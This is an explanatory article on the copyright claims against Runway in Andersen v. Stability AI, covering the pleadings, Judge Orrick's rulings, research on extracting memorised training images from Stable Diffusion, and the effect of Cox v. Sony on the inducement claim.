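# Runway as a defendant in Andersen v. Stability AI

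## How Runway came to be sued over Stable Diffusion

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is a copyright lawsuit that a group of visual artists brought in the federal court in San Francisco over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway AI, a New York company founded in 2018. The artists accuse Runway of copying their work without permission to train one version of the model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then giving that version away. The two remaining claims against Runway are that it infringed copyright itself (direct infringement) and that it induced others to infringe. The suit is a proposed class action, in which the artists seek court approval to sue on behalf of a larger group. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which both sides filed in January 2026, the artists estimated that the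 group numbers in the millions, and the defendants said they would oppose its approval. As of December 2026, no court has found Runway liable or cleared it. The next major hearing is on summary judgment, a decision on the evidence without a trial where no material fact is in real dispute. Judge William Orrick moved it from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits.

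### Who made Stable Diffusion

Developers train an image model by adding random noise to captioned images and adjusting the model until it can remove the noise. The model can then start from pure noise and generate a new picture, guided by a numerical representation of the user's prompt. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, which determines the model's output. Anyone with the weights and the software to run them can make pictures without the developer's involvement.

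The artists trace the technology to CompVis, a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2023), they identify two former members of the group, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, as principal developers of what became Stable Diffusion. By then, Rombach worked for Stability and Esser for Runway. The artists also allege that the two companies collaborated on training and releasing the whole series of models. In September 2022, Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, described Stable Diffusion as "a collaboration that we did with a whole bunch of people". His description fits that allegation but doesn't show who did what. Rombach's and Esser's later jobs don't show which company ran a particular training run either.

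The artists attribute Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Runway, which they say trained it between April and October 2022, and versions 2.0 and XL 1.0 to Stability. They accuse DeviantArt, an online community for artists, of copying version 1.4 into its own image generator, DreamUp, and they call the result the "DreamUp–CompVis Model". Orrick described Runway's alleged role slightly more loosely in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), as having "trained or assisted in the training" of at least version 1.5.

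According to the artists, Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022. From then on, they allege, Runway offered it on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, under a licence that let anyone download, use and deploy it for free. They say Runway also built the model into AI Magic Tools, a commercial image generator on its own website.

### The list of five billion pictures

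According to the amended complaint, Runway stated on its Hugging Face page that version 1.5 was trained on LAION-5B, a dataset from LAION, an organisation in Hamburg that gives away material for machine learning. The dataset has 5.85 billion records and contains no images. Each record lists an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, one of which estimates how likely the image is to carry a watermark. The artists say that one record links to a graphite drawing of a serf and greyhounds on the website of Karla Ortiz, one of the plaintiffs, and repeats Ortiz's caption word for word.

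LAION started from Common Crawl, an archive of about 250 billion web pages. It extracted the addresses of images that had captions, downloaded the images, and used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, to discard the poor matches. Then it published the list. Its researchers recommended in bold type that people use LAION-5B in its current form only for academic research, and the artists accuse all four defendants of disregarding this. It is less clear who paid for the dataset. Mostaque wrote in August 2022 that he had funded LAION. After the artists sued, he wrote that Stability had funded neither LAION nor CompVis.

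LAION-5B is only a list, so a developer has to download the images before training can begin, and LAION supplies a tool for doing so. The download step is important to the case against Runway because the artists argue that anyone who trained a model on LAION-5B must have copied images, including theirs.

That is a good argument about downloading, but it applies only to whoever ran the download, and the line that the artists quote from Runway's page identifies the dataset without saying who trained the model. In 2026, Runway took its own position on who did. A picture's place in the list also doesn't establish that it was used in a particular training run. Stability described the data for version 2.0 as "LAION-5B and subsets", so a developer may well use only part of the list. The artists' dates are slightly off as well. They put the release of LAION-5B in October 2022, six months after Runway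 supposedly started training on it, most likely because the paper describing the dataset came out that October.

### A first complaint without Runway

Runway was not a defendant for most of the case's first year. Three artists, Kelly McKernan, Ortiz and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, filed the original *Complaint* (2023) against Stability, Midjourney and DeviantArt on 13 January 2023. At the time, they alleged that Stability had created Stable Diffusion and released it in August 2022, and that LAION had gathered the images at Stability's direction, which left no obvious role for Runway.

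Each defendant responded with a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out claims before anyone gathers evidence. The judge deciding such a motion assumes that the alleged facts are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether those facts make it plausible that the defendant is liable. This test comes from two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The plaintiff need not prove anything yet, but must show more than a "sheer possibility" of unlawful conduct and must support conclusions with facts. When the artists' copyright claims later survived a second round of motions, one of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick, wrote in *The end of the beginning* that this was not a victory and "only means we get to start".

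In the first round, Orrick dismissed nearly all of the complaint, leaving only Andersen's claim of direct infringement against Stability. He called the complaint "defective in numerous respects" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023), dated 30 October 2023.

Orrick did not require Andersen to list which of her registered works LAION had scraped. She had found some of them by searching her name on a website that looks through the LAION datasets. Because five billion images had been scraped, he thought it plausible that everything in her registered collections that was online had been included, and he left the defendants to test this with evidence later. The direct claim against DeviantArt failed because the artists had alleged no specific facts showing that the company took any active part in scraping the images or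 creating the training set.

Orrick let the artists amend their complaint. They had to state what each company had done, by name, instead of referring to the "defendants" collectively. They also had to explain what they meant by saying that Stable Diffusion contains "compressed copies" of the training images, and allege facts to support that claim.

US law generally requires copyright owners to register a work before suing over it. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered theirs, and their lawyer said at the hearing that they were not asserting copyright claims. Orrick also dismissed those claims with prejudice, meaning permanently, and limited Andersen's to 16 registered collections.

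### Runway and seven more artists

On 29 November 2023 the artists filed the amended complaint, which added Runway as a defendant and seven new plaintiffs: Gerald Brom, Adam Ellis, Julia Kaye, Gregory Manchess, Grzegorz Rutkowski, Hawke Southworth and Jingna Zhang. Orrick's demand for separate pleading was probably much of the reason for adding Runway. Once the artists had to say which company trained which version of Stable Diffusion, they needed a defendant for version 1.5.

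Stability and DeviantArt objected to the new plaintiffs and claims because Orrick had allowed the artists only to fix their old claims. Orrick agreed with the companies about the rule. He explained in his August 2024 order that after a dismissal with leave to fix specific defects, plaintiffs need either the court's permission or the other side's consent to add parties or claims, and these plaintiffs had sought neither.

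The artists had not asked for leave to add the new plaintiffs and claims, but Orrick said that dismissing on this ground would "elevate form over substance". He would have granted leave if they had asked, because the additions did not harm the defendants, and every defendant had already argued against them in its motion. He therefore treated the artists as having asked implicitly and allowed them to include the additions in a Second Amended Complaint. The objections concerned the artists and claims, and Orrick did not treat the addition of Runway as a separate problem when he ruled on them.

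### The four counts and who brings them

The artists numbered their claims in one sequence across all the defendants. Runway's are counts 11 to 14.

| Count | Claim | What the artists say Runway did | Who brings it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Direct copyright infringement | Copied registered works to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, then distributed the model | Six artists, a proposed subclass, and Ortiz individually |
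| 12 | Induced infringement | Gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 away so that others would infringe | The same six artists and the subclass |
| 13 | Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Removed or altered copyright management information, such as signatures, watermarks and captions | All ten artists and the broader proposed classes |
| 14 | Unjust enrichment under California law | Profited unfairly from the artists' works | All ten artists and the broader proposed classes |

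The six are Andersen, Zhang, Brom, Manchess, Kaye and Ellis. Each had works in LAION-5B whose copyright was already registered when the original complaint was filed. They hope to represent a subclass of other American owners of registered works in the dataset that the defendants used for training. *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Runway AI, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) counts 121 of the artists' images in LAION-5B, 84 of which are covered by the 29 registrations attached to the complaint.

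Ortiz is listed separately because she falls outside the definition that covers the six. According to a footnote in the amended complaint, she registered her works only after the original complaint and does not seek to bring infringement claims against Stability, Midjourney or DeviantArt. Orrick had already permanently dismissed those claims. But the artists first sued Runway in November 2023, when Ortiz already had her registrations, so she could bring a new claim against it. That is the natural reading of the words "Karla Ortiz Individually" in the heading of count 11. She is not part of count 12.

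McKernan, Southworth and Rutkowski claimed no registrations, so their only claims against Runway were counts 13 and 14, which did not depend on registration. The artists filed their Second Amended Complaint on 31 October 2024. The *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2024), from that December, lists eight plaintiffs, without McKernan and Southworth. By then the case against Runway had shrunk to direct and induced infringement, and no longer included the two counts they had joined. Rutkowski stayed in the suit because he was also among the artists who accused Midjourney of trading on their names and styles.

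Count 11 rests on section 106 of the Copyright Act, which gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work, adapt it into a derivative work, distribute copies of it, and perform or display it publicly. To win on direct infringement, a plaintiff has to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant violated at least one of these rights. A company can infringe without intending to, though its state of mind can affect the damages.

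The artists rely on the statute's broad definitions. A copy is any material object in which someone has fixed a work and from which a person can perceive it, with the help of a machine if necessary. A derivative work is one based on an earlier work, such as an abridgment or a condensation. The artists say that Runway copied their pictures to train the model (the training theory), that the trained model is itself a copy or derivative work (the model theory), and that releasing the model amounted to distributing their pictures (the distribution theory). Because violating a single right is enough, count 11 can succeed even if two of those theories fail.

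## Whether training, the model and its release copied the artists' works

Runway filed its motion to dismiss on 8 February 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, a list of filings in the case. The motion did not challenge the training theory. As quoted in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Runway AI, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss*, Runway "accepts" that the artists had stated a direct infringement claim by alleging that it acquired copies of billions of images, including theirs, to train the model. The theory depends only on the download step, because whoever trained the model on LAION-5B must first have copied the pictures. The same claim against Stability had already survived a motion to dismiss in October 2023.

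The artists call this a concession, and at one point they overstate it, writing that because Runway conceded the theory, its version of Stable Diffusion must have learned from their works. A defendant that leaves a claim unchallenged at this stage accepts only that the artists have alleged enough for the claim to proceed. Runway could still deny that it ran the training or that a particular picture was in the data, and it could still argue fair use.

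The artists also thought the concession should end the argument over count 11. Orrick had told Stability in November 2023 that a claim he allows to proceed "includes the theories that have not yet been adjudicated on the merits". Runway answered that it was a new party facing new allegations, and asked him to dismiss the model and distribution theories. It had good reason to ask, because version 1.5 was trained once, in 2022, but every download of the model makes another copy of the artists' pictures if the weights are themselves a copy.

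### Whether a file of numbers can be a copy

The model theory relies on the Copyright Act's definition of a copy, which includes objects that only a machine can read. The artists allege that the weights hold protected expression from their pictures and that software makes it visible, much as a player does with a DVD. If so, Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a copy. The artists argue in the alternative that the model is a derivative work because it transforms their pictures into another form.

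Runway objected that Stable Diffusion "is a statistical model" and "is not an image", and called the difference fundamental. The artists replied that a film is the same work on celluloid, videotape or Blu-ray, and that courts have upheld infringement claims over photographs that copied a dance. They added that a hard drive isn't an image either, yet Runway accepted that they had a claim over the pictures it allegedly downloaded and stored.

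The hard drive comparison is a good answer to the objection as Runway put it, since an object doesn't have to look like a picture to hold one. But it only partly supports the artists' case, because a computer can read back every picture on a hard drive exactly. Whether anyone can recover the artists' pictures from the weights is a question of fact, and most of the argument over the model theory is about that question.

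The two sides also disagreed about how close a match the law requires. Runway said that infringement requires "substantial similarity" between the works. The artists said that similarity is irrelevant where a defendant copied whole works, because courts use it to infer copying when they lack direct evidence. Their argument applies well to the training theory, where the alleged copies are complete downloads, but less well to the model theory, because the parties dispute what the weights contain.

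### Two gigabytes

Stability's Emad Mostaque said in a September 2022 interview that the developers had "compressed" 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into "a two-gigabyte file that can recreate any of those". The artists cite seven such statements from Mostaque or Stability, and use them against Runway because they say the two companies built the models together. Mostaque ran a different company, though, and gave the interview a month before the release of version 1.5.

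Runway replied that it "strain[s] credulity" to think that anyone could compress billions of images into a few gigabytes. Mostaque's own numbers imply a compression ratio of 50,000 to 1. Two gigabytes spread over all 5.85 billion records in LAION-5B comes to about a third of a byte per image, or less than three bits.

Both inputs, the file size and the number of images, are wrong for the model in question. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that version 1.4 has 890 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 160 million images. Version 1.5 has the same number of parameters because it continues the training of 1.4. At four bytes per parameter, the file is about 3.6 gigabytes, or half that at two bytes. The size of the training set is less certain. Ryan Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training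 Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) identifies the training set as LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion images. The difference may come from counting different stages of training.

| File size | Number of images | Average space per image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GB (Mostaque's figure) | 5.85 billion | 0.34 bytes |
| 3.6 GB | 2 billion | 1.8 bytes |
| 3.6 GB | 160 million | 22 bytes |

Even 22 bytes is far too little to store a picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the size that Stable Diffusion generates, takes up 786,432 bytes uncompressed. So Runway was right to doubt that the model could recreate "any" of its training images, at least faithfully.

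But an average can't rule out that the model stores a few pictures. Each time a picture comes up in training, the developer's software adjusts the weights slightly towards reconstructing it, so a picture that appears hundreds of times has far more influence than one that appears once. A hundred pictures at 50,000 bytes each would need five megabytes, around 0.14% of a 3.6-gigabyte file, though this only indicates scale because the weights don't hold pictures as separate files. The arithmetic is therefore evidence against the claim that the model contains every picture, but almost no evidence about whether it contains some heavily repeated ones. The artists need to show more than that, because they allege that version 1.5 can reproduce protected expression from each of their registered works in LAION-5B.

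### Getting training images back out

The paper by Nasr and colleagues appears in the court filings as the Carlini paper, after its co-author Nicholas Carlini. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4. They picked the 350,000 most-duplicated images in its training data, used their captions as prompts, and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. Different random starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 came out nearly identical, the researchers treated this as a sign of memorisation and compared the result with the training image.

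The researchers found 94 images that matched under a strict numerical measure. They also checked the top 1,000 candidates by eye and reported 13 more, for a total of 109, although 94 plus 13 is 107. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. When the researchers tried the 10,000 most unusual images instead, they recovered none.

If the total is 109, the researchers succeeded with one in every 3,200 images they tried, and these were the images most likely to succeed. The rate for ordinary pictures is presumably much lower. But the total does not include everything the model memorised, because the researchers tried only a small part of the training data and counted only near-exact copies. They did not count a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama, for example, because it matched no particular photograph. Copyright law can cover looser resemblances than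 near-exact copies.

Photographs of recognisable people made up 58% of the images the researchers recovered, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%, so most of the images were not art. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use. The researchers took no side on whether this kind of memorisation means that a model "contains" its training data, and noted that lawyers and engineers were still debating it.

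Webster found that some memorised images appear after a single denoising step, so finding them takes much less computation. He also reported an earlier finding that nearly a third of the two billion training images were near-duplicates. The artists' third paper, by Stephen Casper, found Stable Diffusion very good at convincingly imitating the style of an artist named in the prompt, according to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Runway AI, Inc.'s Request for Judicial Notice* (2024). This is weaker evidence of copying because, as the artists acknowledge, copyright doesn't ordinarily protect style.

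Runway argued that the Carlini paper "actually undercuts" the artists' case and that the other two papers do not show that the model stores the artists' registered works. Given the numbers above, Runway fairly describes what the papers prove about these particular artists, but this is not a good argument that the model stores nothing.

Later work has made that second position harder to defend. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered training images from version 1.4 without a prompt, so a prompt can't have supplied the pictures. They added noise to an image, had the model remove it, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. The image often drifted until it settled on one picture and stayed there for hundreds or thousands of cycles. Reverse image searches found close matches on the web, including logos and a stock image of a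 living room that online shops use to display prints.

The same method also distinguished copies from imitations. When the researchers prompted the model for the "Abbey Road" album cover, it settled on pictures that shared the cover's idea but never reproduced it. Those pictures lasted only a few cycles after the researchers removed the prompt. With a memorised photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, four of five runs kept the same image for another 1,000 cycles without the prompt.

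*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tests version 1.5 itself. It compares the model's output with training images and uses 300 control captions to measure how much resemblance arises by chance. Of 61 images examined, the test certified 35 as memorised, with no false alarms among the controls. It certified 36 for version 1.4, including 32 of the same images. Because version 1.5 continues the training of 1.4 on the same data, the overlap can't show whether the later training memorised those images or version 1.5 inherited them from 1.4.

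If version 1.5 inherited most of its memorised images from 1.4, whoever trained 1.5 may have added few of them. But the training theory depends only on downloading, not on memorisation. Under the other two theories, it may not matter who put a picture into the weights, as long as Runway copied or released a file that contained it.

### Chefs, teachers and a photocopier

The artists also tested Runway's image generator by typing "chef" and "teacher" and then adding their own names. They say the results immediately evoked the protected content of each artist's work. Runway called the pictures "remarkably dissimilar to any of Plaintiffs' registered works". The artists disagreed, but said similarity didn't matter because in October 2023 Orrick had suggested only that it would help their case if users could make new works by referring to the artists' works by name.

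These examples suggest that the model learned to associate names with particular looks, but they and the Casper paper are poor evidence that it stored particular pictures.

In a second set of examples, the artists uploaded works by seven of them to Runway's Image Variation tool, which generates new versions of a user's picture. Runway said this was like accusing a photocopier of infringement. The artists answered that the tool keeps none of the original pixels. It turns the upload into a CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image, and uses that list to guide the model. They argued that since a person can't make sense of those numbers, the resemblance between the outputs and the uploaded works must come from copies stored in the model.

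Runway's comparison is too simple, but the artists' conclusion doesn't follow. Numbers that a person can't interpret can still carry a lot of information about a picture, so the resemblance could come from the uploaded picture. Uploading pictures made after training ended would be one way to check. If the tool produced equally close variations of those, stored copies could not explain the resemblance.

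### Giving the model away

The distribution theory builds on the model theory and fails if the model theory fails. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a copy of the artists' pictures, then Runway distributed copies when it put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face. Runway answered that the model is neither a copy nor a derivative work, so releasing it did not distribute any of the artists' works.

The distribution theory is easier to prove in one respect, though, because it requires evidence only of who released the file. Under the training theory, the artists need evidence of who downloaded the images, which they may struggle to get if Runway and Stability each say someone else did it.

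### What Orrick decided

Orrick let the whole direct infringement claim proceed without ruling that the model is a copy. In the August 2024 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that he "need not address" the two contested theories because Runway had not challenged the use of images for training. He added that both theories depend on whether the artists' works are "contained, in some manner, in Stable Diffusion as distributed and operated". He wrote that the claim could proceed even though the model might hold the works as mathematical representations, which "is not an impediment to the claim at this juncture".

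Orrick cited Mostaque's statements, the research papers and the prompts with artists' names as support for the allegations. He left for summary judgment whether evidence backs each theory and whether the artists must choose between them. The derivative-work theory seems weaker than the others. In a footnote about DeviantArt, Orrick said that he did not need to decide it and acknowledged that he and other judges had questioned it.

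The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, highlights the remark about mathematical representations in *Top Takeaways from Order in the Andersen v. Stability AI Copyright Case*. The group says it would be "a huge win for copyright owners" if courts accept that such representations are just another medium for a work. But it also warns readers not to treat the order as a sign of who will prevail.

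Runway asked Orrick to take judicial notice of the full text of the three research papers, which would have let him consider material from outside the complaint. The artists objected that Runway was trying to argue about facts before anyone had gathered evidence, and that they had cited Webster's paper only once. Orrick refused to use the papers' full contents "to resolve disputes of fact". The same limit applied to DeviantArt's point that the Carlini researchers had found only 109 near-copies. This helped the artists, who could rely on extraction being possible, while the defendants couldn't yet rely on how rare it is. Both sides can use the numbers at summary judgment.

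Runway also argued that if the software was open source, the artists should be able to point to where it stores their works. Orrick was satisfied by their allegation that parts of the models, including weights files, are not open for everyone to inspect. That allegation is in tension with their claim that Runway let anyone download version 1.5. A better reply would have been that access doesn't help much, because the weights are a list of 890 million numbers with nothing to mark where one picture ends and another begins.

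Finally, Runway relied on *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about language models Meta had trained on books. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim that the models were themselves derivative works, because nobody could understand them as "a recasting or adaptation" of the authors' books. He also dismissed a claim about the models' output because the authors had not alleged that any of it resembled their books, but he let them amend. Orrick found the image generators and the allegations about them "materially different". The difference in the allegations is more convincing than the difference in the models. The artists had cited research in which Stable Diffusion reproduced training images, but Chhabria's reasoning about recasting seems to apply about as well to image weights as to language weights.

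### Two European rulings on the same question

By early 2024, the parties in *Andersen* had already written at length about the copyright status of models themselves. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) therefore exaggerates a little in saying that courts and litigants paid the question little attention until November 2025. Two European courts ruled on it that month and reached opposite results.

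In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because a model that does not store or reproduce works cannot be an infringing copy of them. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. It held that OpenAI's language models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, which simple prompts could extract, and that this memorisation amounted to reproduction inside the models.

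Neither ruling binds Orrick, and each applied a different statute to different evidence. *Getty* is the bigger problem for the artists because it concerned Stable Diffusion. *GEMA* helps them by supporting the principle that weights can hold a copy, but GEMA could show that the model had reproduced the lyrics at issue. The artists have no evidence that direct, and Orrick observed that they had not alleged that Stable Diffusion can produce a work identical to one of theirs.

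Two academic works support the principle too. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) argues that a memorised work inside a model is legally a reproduction, even if a prompt doesn't always bring it out. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes a similar theory, under which a model is a copy of every work it can generate, whether or not anyone ever generates it. On either view, the artists would have to show that version 1.5 memorised or can generate their own pictures. They could test this by running the Carlini experiment on the 84 images covered by their registrations, which would mean generating only 42,000 pictures, compared with 175 million in the original. Finding no matches wouldn't rule out looser copying, but a handful of matches would be far better evidence than anything Mostaque said.

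## Whether Runway induced others to infringe, and the claims it defeated

Count 12 concerns what other people did with Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway released it. The Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for someone else's infringement, but courts have long recognised a few kinds of indirect liability. Under one of them, induced infringement, a company is liable if it distributes a product intending people to use it to infringe, and they do so.

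In its March 2024 brief for the artists, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm took the elements of the inducement claim from *Columbia Pictures v. Fung*, a 2013 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Orrick. Under *Fung*, a defendant is liable if it distributed a product with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright, and the distribution caused other people to infringe. Runway argued that the artists had failed to allege either that others infringed or that Runway aimed to promote infringement.

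### A video recorder and a file-sharing service

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court summarised two older cases on what counts as aiming at infringement. In the first, *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), copyright owners sued Sony, which made the Betamax video recorder. People could use it lawfully, to record a programme and watch it later, or unlawfully, to copy programmes and sell them. A lower court had found that infringement was either the recorder's most conspicuous use or its major one. The Supreme Court still ruled for Sony because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". A court could not infer from the sale of such a product that the seller wanted people to infringe.

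In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but they marketed it as a tool for infringement. They advertised to people who had used earlier infringing services, installed no filters, and made more money the more people used the software. The Court held that a jury could find them liable. When a product has lawful uses, a court cannot presume from its sale alone that the seller intended infringement, but the seller can still be liable if other evidence shows that intent.

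Stable Diffusion 1.5 looks more like the recorder. A user can generate a picture of a lighthouse at sunset without naming any artist or copying any picture. If Runway had advertised the model as a way to get Sarah Andersen's comics without paying for them, the case would look much more like *Grokster*. It doesn't help either side much that the model was free, since the question is what Runway encouraged people to do with it.

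But the comparison with a recorder depends on the file containing no one else's work. If the weights contain the artists' pictures, the model is more like a recorder sold with pirated films already on it, and the buyer has an infringing copy before using it.

### Runway's three objections

Runway objected that the artists had identified no specific act of infringement by anyone else. The artists answered that every download of the model infringes because the model is itself an infringing copy. They named no downloaders, but pointed out that GitHub and Hugging Face exist so that people can download things, and quoted Emad Mostaque calling version 1.5 "the most popular model by far" from a for-profit company.

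It is easy to infer that many people downloaded the model. Whether they infringed by doing so depends entirely on the model theory. If the weights contain nothing protected, the downloads were lawful, and the artists need to find someone who used the model to make a picture that infringes one of theirs. Pictures the artists made themselves with Runway's tools probably don't qualify, because owners don't infringe by copying their own work.

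If the model theory is right, however, the artists hardly need count 12, because Runway would already be liable under the distribution theory, which doesn't require proof of intent. Inducement would mainly add liability for the further copies that downloaders made and passed on. Stability made a similar argument when it called the inducement claim against it a repackaged direct claim. Orrick replied that any overlap depends on how Stable Diffusion works and how people use it, and left the question for summary judgment.

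Runway also objected that the damaging statements came from Stability's executives, not its own. This was its best point, and the artists' reply was weak. They said Runway promoted infringement by giving the model away on public websites and building it into products it sold. For advertising, they cited a passage in their complaint alleging that the companies "routinely advertise the Stability Models' ability to mimic artwork". That allegation was again about Stability's models, though Runway had objected to the artists' reliance on Stability. The ability to mimic artwork may also mean only the ability to imitate style, which copyright doesn't ordinarily protect.

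The artists also relied on *Grokster* to argue that Runway had taken no steps they knew of to filter out infringement, and that its profits depended on heavy infringing use. Runway could have put filters in AI Magic Tools, but it had much less control over the downloadable model. The profit argument also fits AI Magic Tools better than the model, which Runway gave away. The artists acknowledged that they had no explicit internal messages from Runway, and explained that they had not yet had discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

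Finally, Runway objected that the artists had not alleged that version 1.5 lacks substantial lawful uses. The artists replied that this was a defence for Runway to raise and support later, and that the models were in any case "fundamentally built on infringement" because training requires copying. The second reply confuses how Runway made the model with what people can do with it. People could still lawfully record television with a video recorder built using stolen tools. The artists had a stronger argument that lawful uses don't excuse a company that set out to promote unlawful ones, but it depended on the evidence of Runway's aims.

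### From knowledge to purpose

Orrick allowed the induced infringement claim against Runway to proceed. In his August 2024 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he first dealt with the matching claim against Stability, and much of his reasoning about Runway depends on that discussion. He thought the case unlike *Sony*, in which the copyright owners had no evidence of intent even after discovery. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built largely on copyrighted works and that its operation "necessarily invokes copies or protected elements of those works". He therefore found it plausible that people infringe when they use the model, and that Stability "created [it] to facilitate that infringement by design". As with the direct claim, he relied on Mostaque's remark and the extraction research. Stability said that any reproduction of training images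 was a glitch, and Orrick said the parties could test this later.

The judge had no comparable remark by a Runway executive. He reasoned that because Runway allegedly helped train and develop Stable Diffusion, it knew that the model uses or invokes the training images when it runs. He found this knowledge, together with the model's release on popular coding websites and the sale of products such as AI Magic Tools, enough at this stage. In a footnote, he rejected the objection about lawful uses for the reasons he had given about Stability.

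These facts show a good deal about what Runway knew and did, but little about what it wanted. Even its knowledge is open to question. The main paper on extracting training images appeared in 2023, months after Runway released version 1.5, so having trained the model doesn't prove that Runway knew in October 2022 that the model could reproduce those images. The artists could reply that Runway kept offering the model after the paper appeared.

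Putting the model on GitHub shows that Runway wanted people to download it. But that shows a purpose to promote infringement only if downloading the model infringes, which again assumes the model theory. Selling AI Magic Tools shows that Runway wanted customers to make pictures, as do most companies that sell creative software. Orrick had to assume that the artists' works are in the model and are used whenever someone runs it, and on that assumption his inference was reasonable. Without it, little in the allegations distinguishes Runway from the maker of the Betamax.

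### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court made the difference between knowledge and purpose much more important. Sony Music and other owners of music copyrights had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, for continuing to serve people it knew were pirating songs. Over about two years, a company working for the copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices of apparent infringement. In the period covered by the claim, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the owners $1 billion.

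The US Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as in *Grokster*, or that the provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough, and neither is failing to stop them.

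Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox wasn't liable but thought the majority's limits had no basis in precedent. She would have preserved other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy.

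The majority's rule weakens count 12 as Orrick left it, because he started from what Runway knew, and under *Cox* knowledge isn't enough to support the claim. The artists had also relied on *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, a 2007 Ninth Circuit decision, for the idea that a court may impute intent to a service provider that knowingly fails to prevent infringement. That idea is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) reads the majority as "seemingly" rejecting the older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution to the infringement was enough.

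The artists seem to have a weak argument for limiting *Cox* to internet providers. They could point out that Thomas wrote about the provider of "a service", while Runway released a file. But Thomas took his two routes from cases about a video recorder and a piece of software, and the rule he rejected was about "supplying a product" with knowledge that the recipient will infringe.

*Cox* doesn't undo the 2024 ruling, which concerned only what the artists had alleged. It probably affects what they must prove at summary judgment, though this is an inference from the two decisions. They could look in Runway's internal messages and marketing for specific encouragement to infringe. Or they could argue that version 1.5 has no lawful uses because every download copies their pictures, which again requires the model theory. Stability has invoked *Cox* in a separate suit over car photographs, and Runway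 made similar arguments there, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

### Signatures, watermarks and captions

Runway did better against count 13, which concerned copyright management information. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids supplying false information of this kind, or removing or altering genuine information. In both cases the defendant must know what it is doing and also know or intend that this will help someone infringe or hide an infringement. Lawyers call this requirement "double scienter".

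The artists' claim about false information relied on the licence for version 1.5, which they said names Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and other contributors as the model's copyright holders. They argued that the model contains their pictures, so the licence credits the wrong people with them. Orrick had rejected the same argument about Stability's licence. He found it implausible that a reader would take a claim to rights in Stable Diffusion as a claim about the pictures used to make it, and he agreed with Stability that the artists had not adequately alleged the required knowledge and intent. He called Runway's arguments "materially identical" to Stability's and dismissed the claim against Runway too. This seems right even if the model theory is correct, because a reader told that Esser holds rights in a model would not conclude that he also created the pictures in it, such as Andersen's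 comic *Sarah's Scribbles*.

The claim about removal was stronger. The artists said that Runway copied pictures with signatures, watermarks and captions, and that training is designed to remove or alter these details. To show that Runway knew about them, they pointed to the watermark scores in LAION-5B. They alleged that Runway could have used the scores to avoid marked pictures but chose not to because marked pictures tend to be of higher quality. That is decent evidence that Runway knew the marks were there, but choosing marked pictures doesn't show that Runway removed the marks.

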